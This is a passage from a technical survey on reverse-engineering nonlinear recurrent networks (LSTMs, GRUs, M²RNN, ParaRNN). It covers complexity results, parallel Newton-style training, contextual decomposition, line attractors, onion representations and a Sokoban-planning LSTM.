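Extending this table indefinitely gives a Hankel matrix, whose rank is the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton that computes the function. Each new row has a nonzero entry in a column where all earlier rows have zeros, so the rank grows without limit and no finite weighted automaton can compute the function.

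A saturated LSTM with a single memory coordinate does compute it, on strings of "a"s followed by "b"s. Its input gate is always open at "a", but opens at "b" only if h_{t−1} indicates that the count is above zero. A layer whose gates read only the input can add and subtract, but its gates cannot respond to the count reaching zero. The connection from h_{t−1} to the input gate, which makes the LSTM's weights depend on its history, is therefore also the obstacle to a finite automaton.

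Saturated GRUs are rational because they have finitely many configurations, but there can be too many to expand easily. A saturated GRU with 100 coordinates, each −1, 0 or 1, has up to 3¹⁰⁰ configurations (about 5 × 10⁴⁷). Merrill (2021) likewise warns in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* that the equivalent automaton can need a very large number of states.

The Hankel result therefore rules out one kind of compact expansion, a sum over the paths of a fixed finite automaton that holds for texts of any length. It does not rule out a short explanation, since "count up, count down, stop at zero" describes the LSTM's cell completely. The GRU, by contrast, may have an automaton that nobody could read. Merrill and colleagues left the extension to ordinary, unsaturated networks for later work.

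In Merrill's notes, "sLSTM" means the saturated LSTM. The xLSTM cell of the same name dates from 2024, so these proofs do not cover it.

### The 2026 complexity results

Merrill and colleagues (2026) compare recurrent layers by the hardest problems they can solve. They use complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. The table below lists the classes from smallest to largest, and the last column gives the number of parallel steps that are enough for n tokens.

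| Recurrence | Class | Parallel steps |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (S4, Mamba) | TC⁰ | about log n |
| Delta rule (DeltaNet, RWKV-7) | PNC¹ | barely more than log n |
| Nonlinear, numbers with about log n digits | L | about log² n |
| Nonlinear, numbers with many more digits | P | no comparable bound known |

For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, log n is 16 to 20 and log² n is 256 to 400. The nonlinear results concern recurrences whose update is a small neural network, not the LSTM or GRU in particular. (*M²RNN* groups Gated DeltaNet with the diagonal models, but its erasing matrices are not diagonal.)

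The last two classes differ from the others on the problem of following a path through a graph. The model reads a starting node and then a sorted list of edges, with at most one edge out of each node, and must decide whether the path reaches a target. A nonlinear recurrence keeps the current node in its state, compares each edge it reads with that node, and moves along the edge if it begins there.

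In experiments, all the models learned this task on graphs of up to 100 nodes. On graphs of up to 300 nodes, only the nonlinear network stayed near perfect, while Mamba, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and a transformer became much less accurate. The theory predicts this ordering, though a model can also fail on longer inputs because of how it was trained.

Merrill and colleagues' proof for linear layers starts from the same unrolled sum as the gates-fixed expansion, so it bears directly on path expansion. The inputs determine all the transition matrices in this sum, so a computer can calculate them in parallel, multiply them in pairs, then multiply the products in pairs, and so on. If every nonlinear recurrence had an exact expansion of this form, with matrices of a fixed size that simple formulas compute from the tokens, the complexity classes L and PNC¹ would be equal. Whether they are equal is a long-standing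 open question, so the argument rules out such a general expansion only if they differ.

The restriction to a fixed size matters because, for graphs with at most N nodes, a linear recurrence can follow the path if its state has one coordinate per node. The current node's coordinate holds a one, and the edge from i to j applies a matrix that moves the value at coordinate i to coordinate j. This computation is linear, so it can be expanded, but the state grows with the graph. The complexity results don't cover approximate expansions, an expansion recorded on a single text, or what a particular trained network has learned.

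### Solving a nonlinear recurrence with linear ones

A nonlinear recurrence is slow to train because each state has to wait for the one before it. A linear recurrence avoids the wait through a parallel scan, which multiplies the transition matrices in whatever grouping is convenient. Lim, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length*, found a way to use scans for nonlinear networks too. Their method, DEER, is a form of Newton's method for solving equations:

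1. Guess the state at every token, g_1 to g_T.
2. At each token, replace the update f by its tangent at the guess, which gives the linear recurrence h_t = f(g_{t−1}, x_t) + J_t (h_{t−1} − g_{t−1}). The Jacobian J_t is the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one.
3. Solve this recurrence with a scan, take the solution as the next guess, and repeat.

In the tanh example, guessing zero for every state gives 0.762 and 1.401 after one round. The second value is impossible because tanh is always below 1, but the first is already correct, so the next round gives the correct second state, 0.987.

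Lim and colleagues warned that the iteration might not converge from a poor initial guess. *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024) proved that it always converges within T rounds for T tokens, because each round makes at least one more state correct. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) traces this result to a 1989 paper. T rounds take at least as long as running the network in order, so the guarantee does not ensure a speedup, but in practice a few rounds can be enough.

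For a state with n coordinates, storing a full Jacobian takes n² numbers and multiplying two takes about n³ operations. To avoid this, *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) modifies the GRU and LSTM to use diagonal state matrices. Each coordinate's update then uses only its own past, and later MLP layers mix the coordinates. Three rounds were enough in all the paper's experiments.

### Is the last linearisation a path expansion?

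Once the guess equals the true trajectory h*, DEER's linear recurrence is

h_t = J_t h_{t−1} + b_t, with b_t = f(h*_{t−1}, x_t) − J_t h*_{t−1}

Unrolling the recurrence gives h_t as a sum of terms J_t ⋯ J_{s+1} b_s, one for each token s. This sum looks like a path expansion and reproduces the state exactly. In the tanh example, J_2 is 0.05, the first token's term is 0.04 and the second's is 0.95.

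However, the second token's term also depends on the first token, because its offset b_2 contains the state that the first token produced. If the first input were 0, b_2 would be 0.76 instead of 0.95. In an input-gated layer, the Jacobian is the transition matrix and the offset is the token's write, and neither depends on the state. Newton's method therefore finishes in one round, as Danieli and colleagues note.

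The choice of multiplier is also arbitrary. *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* points out that the iteration still reaches the true states if arbitrary matrices replace the Jacobians. Every choice therefore yields a linear recurrence with the right trajectory, and each divides the credit differently. For the tanh example:

| Multiplier on the first state | First token's term | Second token's term | Sum |
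|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 (the derivative) | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.78 (frozen ratio of the tanh's output to its input) | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 1.30 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

The same trick works on a single run of Mamba-2, but there the true transition matrix is the only choice that gives the right answer for every starting state and every edit of the state. A nonlinear recurrence has no multiplier with that property.

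In practice, researchers choose the matrices for speed. *Parallel Broyden Methods for Efficiently Evaluating Nonlinear State Space Models* (2026) compares exact Jacobians, their diagonals alone, and diagonal-plus-low-rank approximations. Exact Jacobians needed the fewest rounds and diagonal ones the most, but the diagonal version was fastest on a network whose derivatives take little compute. All these methods are meant to compute the same states, so their speed doesn't show which split of the credit is right.

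A derivative measures how the state responds to a small change in an input, not how much the input contributes. In the tanh example, the derivatives of the final state with respect to the two inputs are 0.021 and 0.025. Multiplying each by its input and adding gives 0.05, far below the final state of 0.99, because a nearly saturated tanh barely responds to small changes. Deleting the first input lowers the state by 0.226, about ten times the drop estimated from its derivative.

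The Jacobians are still useful for predicting the later effect of a very small edit to the state. Their product includes the edit's influence on the gates, which freezing the gates leaves out. How small the edit must be depends on the network. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) reports that the Jacobians diverge when the dynamics are unstable on average, and a linear prediction then soon becomes worthless.

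Analysing the whole sequence of linearisations may be more promising than analysing only the last one. Each round of DEER is a recurrence that is linear in its state, with multipliers computed from the previous round's output. A network that converges in three rounds therefore behaves like a stack of three input-gated layers, and the tools for such stacks would apply, including the analysis of how one layer sets another's gates. The papers on parallel training do not use the rounds this way. An obvious objection is that the early rounds are solver steps that the network never computes when it runs token by token.

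### Nonlinear recurrences at language-model scale

These questions became practical again when nonlinear recurrences returned to language modelling. Danieli and colleagues at Apple trained models of about seven billion parameters with their adapted cells. Perplexity was 9.16 for the LSTM and 9.19 for the GRU, compared with 8.62 for Mamba-2 and 9.55 for a transformer. Single-layer versions of both cells also solved parity, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, on which Mamba-2 and the transformer were close to guessing. (The related-work section of *ParaRNN* swaps xLSTM's two cells and calls the sLSTM linear.)

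Diagonal state matrices make these cells easier to study than a classical LSTM. With them, each coordinate of the GRU is a separate scalar recurrence, so one could plot its new state against its old one for a given input. The drawback is that no coordinate can depend on another within the layer.

*M²RNN* makes the opposite choice. It keeps the mixing, trains token by token, and compensates with a large matrix state. In the notation used for the other layers, its update is

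S_t = f_t S_{t−1} + (1 − f_t) Z_t, with Z_t = tanh(W S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ)

The forget gate f_t depends only on the input, so the state is a weighted sum of past contents Z_j whose weights do not depend on the state. The simplified LSTM of Levy and colleagues had the opposite arrangement, in which each content vector came from one token and the weights depended on the whole history. Here the log-decay sum works as in Mamba-2, but it applies to Z_j, which already mixes token j with all earlier tokens.

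The M²RNN experiments suggest that older nonlinear networks lagged because their states were small, not because they were nonlinear. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for models with seven billion parameters, about one billion of which are active per token.

| Recurrent layers | No attention | With attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14.80 | – |
| Mamba-2 | 13.73 | 13.10 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.89 | 13.51 |
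| M²RNN | 13.80 | 13.00 |
| Mamba-2, one layer replaced by M²RNN | – | 13.01 |
| Gated DeltaNet, one layer replaced by M²RNN | – | 13.07 |

Replacing one layer with a layer that is nonlinear in its state improved the Gated DeltaNet hybrid by 0.44 points but the Mamba-2 hybrid by only 0.09, so the benefit depends heavily on the other layers. Training speed stayed within 6 percent of the Gated DeltaNet hybrid's. If developers adopt this design, a path expansion of such a model would have to handle one layer that is nonlinear in its state among dozens that are not.

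*ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) confines the nonlinearity in another way. Its layer's state is the set of weights of a small neural network, which takes one step of gradient descent at every token. Given the gradients at the hidden layer, the weights follow linear recurrences of the kinds that Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet use. The method starts with a guess for all the gradients, runs those recurrences, computes new gradients from the resulting weights, and repeats.

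Two repetitions approximated a text of 4,000 tokens as accurately as an earlier method and ran 32 times faster. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters had lower perplexity than Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. If the gradients were held fixed, an expansion would have one term per token for each of the inner network's weight matrices. But the gradients depend on the weights they update, so explaining them requires tracing how the weights and gradients affect each other.

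## How have nonlinear recurrent networks been reverse-engineered?

A recurrence that is nonlinear in its own state has no unique split into one term per past token, so researchers have explained these networks in other ways. In 1992, Giles and colleagues grouped a network's hidden states and described the network as a finite automaton that moves between the groups (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Later methods divide a prediction among words by a chosen rule, approximate the network near the states where it settles, or edit the state to find out what it stores. In the most detailed account, of a network that plays a puzzle game, researchers read part of the algorithm from the weights.

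### Dividing an LSTM's prediction among its words

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition. It splits every state of an LSTM into a part β that comes only from a chosen phrase and a part γ that holds everything else. Both parts run forward through the text, and the final β gives the phrase's contribution to each output. At every token, the method takes three steps:

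1. It writes the input to each gate as a sum of contributions from the current token, β, γ and the bias, which is the gate's learned constant.
2. It divides the gate's output among these contributions by adding them one at a time, recording how much each changes the output, and averaging over the possible orders.
3. It multiplies out the products of gates and contents, and assigns each resulting term to β or γ.

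For two contributions to a tanh, the share of the first is

L(y_1) = ½ [tanh(y_1) + tanh(y_1 + y_2) − tanh(y_2)]

In the earlier example h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t), two inputs of 1 give a final state of 0.987. Averaging over both orders of adding the inputs assigns 0.57 to the first input and 0.42 to the second. Always adding the first input first would assign them 0.91 and 0.08. Both divisions sum to the final state, up to rounding.

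The third step also requires choosing where to assign interactions between the phrase and other words. Suppose a phrase has stored 2 in the cell, and the forget gate at a later word is 0.8, with 0.5 coming from the bias and 0.3 from that word. The cell keeps 1.6, of which 0.6 comes from multiplying the later word's 0.3 by the phrase's 2. Murdoch and colleagues assign that 0.6 to γ because another word helped to produce it. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, assign it to the phrase. They point out that in "The keys on the table are", the verb's form depends on "keys", but the words in between affect when that information reaches the output. Discarding those words' gate contributions would lose part of what "keys" contributes.

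The method has produced useful results despite these choices. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", it was the only one of five methods that scored "my favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. On film reviews, its word scores correlated at 0.76 with the coefficients of a simple word-counting model, against 0.72 for the best alternative. On Yelp reviews, however, another method did slightly better (0.56 against 0.52). These correlations are also weak evidence about interactions, because the word-counting model has none.

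Jumelet and colleagues applied their version to a two-layer LSTM language model. For sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb, keeping only the subject's contribution raised accuracy on the verb form from 92 to 100 percent. When they kept only the contribution of the biases, the model always chose the singular verb. Singular is therefore the model's default, and the plural requires evidence, although the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text.

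The exact figures depend on where the bias is placed when averaging over orders. Murdoch and colleagues had always put it first, which makes its share independent of the other contributions. Jumelet and colleagues discovered only after peer review how much this mattered, and switched to averaging over all positions. For simple sentences with a singular subject, accuracy without any interactions with the biases was 7.7 percent with the bias first and 69.7 percent with the full average. Their main conclusion survived the change, but the biases' apparent importance differed greatly between the two methods.

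Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations*, separate the two kinds of error. In their LSTM, the parts added up to the logits with a relative error below 0.00001, but changing the words outside the phrase could still change β, which should mostly depend on the phrase alone. They also measured how much two words depend on each other by subtracting the words' separate scores from their joint score. This measure was higher for words with a closer grammatical link.

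### Linearising where the state settles

Fixed-point analysis looks for a description of the network that holds for many texts. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained LSTMs, GRUs and simpler recurrent networks to judge whether reviews are positive or negative. They then searched for fixed points, which are states h* that the update F leaves almost unchanged when the input is zero. The search minimises ‖h − F(h, 0)‖² from many starting states, and it found about 500 approximate fixed points per network. Near one of them, the update is approximately

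h_t − h* ≈ J (h_{t−1} − h*) + J_in x_t

where J is the Jacobian at h* and J_in is its counterpart for the input. Both are constants, so near a fixed point the network behaves like a time-invariant layer such as S4. A word k steps before the end of the text contributes

J^k J_in x = Σ_a λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_aᵀ J_in x)

Each term is a separate memory that reads direction ℓ_a, writes direction r_a and decays by a factor λ_a at every step.

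In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the fixed points lay close to a line, an arrangement called a line attractor. The state's position along the line represented the network's running estimate of the review's sentiment. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, and neutral words hardly moved it. The longest-lasting memory took about 1,000 tokens to fall to 37 percent of its initial value, and the next two took about 100. The average review has about 175 words, so few memories can hold information from its beginning. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort texts into N classes have attractors that form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes.

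The linear approximation was off by about 10 percent after one step. The errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 percent worse than the LSTM. Linear dynamics are therefore nearly sufficient for the task, but no single linearisation can replace this LSTM.

The line attractor also leaves out word order. A model that only counts words reached 93.4 percent accuracy on Yelp, and the GRU reached 95.8. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, explained most of the difference. Words such as "not" and "extremely" push the GRU's state away from the line, and it takes 5 to 10 tokens to return. While the state is off the line, the network responds differently to the next words. The change in its response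 is approximately

J_in(h) ≈ J_in(h*) + Σ_p (m_pᵀ (h − h*)) A_p

where each m_p is a direction in the state and each A_p is a fixed matrix. With one, two and three terms, this formula captures 83, 96 and 98 percent of the variation across modifier words. Every term multiplies a linear reading of the state by a linear function of the next word, so the interaction has the same form as a bilinear layer.

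Two experiments support this account. Removing the modifier directions from the GRU's state at every step disrupted the effects of context but left the running count intact. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also added modifiers with decaying effects to the word-counting model. This raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57 to 95.63 percent, closing about 90 percent of the gap to the GRU's 95.84. The improved model learned its own weights, so its accuracy shows that such a mechanism is nearly sufficient for the task. The first experiment is better evidence that the GRU uses it.

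Fixed points are less informative when a network's behaviour depends on continual input. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks to imitate systems that jump at random between a few hidden states. Without input, each network settled at a single fixed point, which did not explain the jumps. With the random input used in training, the state moved around a loop, lingering in some regions until a small group of "kick neurons" started a fast transition to the next region. A language model also receives a new token at every step, so it may rarely visit the states where it would settle without input.

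### Storing a sequence by size instead of direction

Many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in its state. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) presents a counterexample. Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30 and then repeat them in order, and examined how the state stores the sequence in between.

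They first expected each position to have its own subspace, or set of directions. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned the rotated coordinates to positions. They then copied the coordinates for some positions from one run into another and checked whether the GRU repeated the altered sequence. They also tried assigning coordinates to pairs of adjacent tokens. Both tests failed completely on the smallest GRUs.

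In those networks, the gates close gradually and all together as the sequence goes on, so each token enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Suppose the scale falls tenfold at each position. The sequence "c a b" then produces

h = e_c + 0.1 e_a + 0.01 e_b

where e_c is the vector for "c". The largest term determines the first output, "c". The GRU receives "c" back as its next input and uses it to remove e_c from the state, which leaves "a" as the largest term. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

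To test the idea, they replaced the token at position j by adding a scaled difference of two learned vectors:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old)

The table gives the accuracy of the original networks and of each kind of edit, in percent.

| State size | Repeating the sequence | Subspace for each token | Subspace for each pair | Edit by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
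| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

At sizes 48 and 64, storage by scale was the only solution Csordás and colleagues found. The last column does not establish this on its own, because editing by scale also works on large networks that have a subspace for each position. The failure of the other edits is stronger evidence. They also showed that the subspace test can work on small networks, because it succeeded on GRUs of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as input. Both a linear classifier and an MLP failed when trained to read the whole sequence at once from the state of a size-64 GRU, but classifiers that removed one token at a time succeeded.

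A method that looks only for directions would detect that "a" is somewhere in the sequence but miss its position, which is encoded only in the vector's size. A token that occurs twice would add to the same direction twice. This is less of a problem for path expansion, because the stored state is still roughly a sum of one scaled vector per token. An expansion could describe how the GRU writes the sequence, but the GRU reads it back nonlinearly.

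Onion representations suit recall in a fixed order, and nobody has shown that language models use them. Csordás and colleagues suspect that other gated recurrent networks would benefit from them too. Large language models also store many features in limited space, which could encourage similar representations.

### A recurrent network that plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a convolutional LSTM that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planner. The network has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. The hidden state of each layer has 32 channels, each a grid the size of the board. The gates read the previous hidden state through kernels that cover three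 by three squares.

Of the 96 channels, 59 are path channels, which store the plan. A high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. Erasing the values that the path channels carried over from the previous step cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent. Doing this to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the rate by 41.3 percent, while doing it to the 37 non-path channels cut it by only 10.5 percent. Editing the box channels made the network take a chosen alternative action in 86.3 percent of cases.

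The network builds a plan in four stages:

1. Kernels that read the image activate path channels near the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. Plan extension kernels carry this activity one square further, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker kernels carry it into the channel for another direction, which makes a turn.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same extension kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, so another route can emerge.
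4. Channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, and the strongest route wins.

The first stage relies on the weights, as the transformer framework does. The two layers that process the image are linear, so Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the layers' weights by each gate's input weights to get a single kernel from pixels to gate. This kernel is exact except at the edges of the board.

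For the later stages, they averaged the kernels over many channels and all the gates. The averages show which way activity spreads and which channels suppress each other, but not how strongly the nonlinear gates respond, so they also needed interventions. When they made the negative values at obstacles positive, the neighbouring part of the plan remained in 85.1 percent of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9 percent in channels for imminent moves. Negative values in the imminent-move channels also select between routes, which may explain the difference.

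The account also led to a change to the weights that let the network solve larger levels. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on larger boards its plans faded before they reached the boxes. Multiplying the kernels that update the state by 1.2 increased the size of the zigzag levels it could solve from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. Larger factors could make the activity chaotic.

The LSTM's memory cell matters less than its design suggests. Replacing the cell with its average value reduced performance by 21 percent, and replacing the forget gates with theirs reduced it by only 2.7 percent. Doing the same to the hidden state or any other gate made the network fail every level. The plan therefore persists mainly through the hidden state that feeds the gates. Levy and colleagues' weighted sum describes the cell, so it would explain little of how this network remembers its plan.

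Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks trained from different random initializations. They describe their account as partial. They could not interpret 21 channels or explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

### Does a language model offer the same footholds?

Each value in the Sokoban network's state corresponds to a square on the board, apart from a small offset that the researchers could correct, so they could compare a channel with the board. A recurrent language model instead combines all past tokens in one state whose coordinates do not correspond to positions in the text.

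Each convolution weight also has a known meaning, such as "one square to the right", which is the same everywhere on the board. The closest counterpart in a language model is the short convolution in Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, whose weights correspond to known distances between tokens. Knowing these distances allowed researchers to find the one-token delay in Mamba's induction circuits. But the recurrence that follows the convolution has no similar structure.

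Gates that act on each coordinate separately limit how freely coordinates can be mixed, as the SiLU does in Mamba-2, but this is not enough to make individual coordinates interpretable. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that individual units of their sentiment LSTM seemed impossible to interpret, and they found the line attractor only when they analysed the whole state.

Sokoban also provides labels for checking an interpretation, since the network's later moves show what it had planned. In language, the next tokens are known, but text usually has no labels for the intermediate facts a model should compute. Grammatical number and review sentiment are exceptions, which helps explain why so much of this research uses them. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that an LSTM without convolutions might learn a different algorithm.

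Even small recurrent networks can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo*, a collection of models that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in 2026, includes recurrent networks with ReLU activations that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. In the larger network, they could read from the weights that five of the 16 neurons compute quantities such as the largest number so far. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that the researchers could not untangle.

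These networks are exactly linear for any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, so each pattern has its own path expansion. Enumerating the patterns works when the input is two numbers, but the count grows exponentially with the input's length. ARC also sets a stricter standard for explanations than the Sokoban study does. An explanation should let one estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as by testing it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. The Sokoban study does not include such an estimate for its network, whose final layers alone have about 800,000 parameters.
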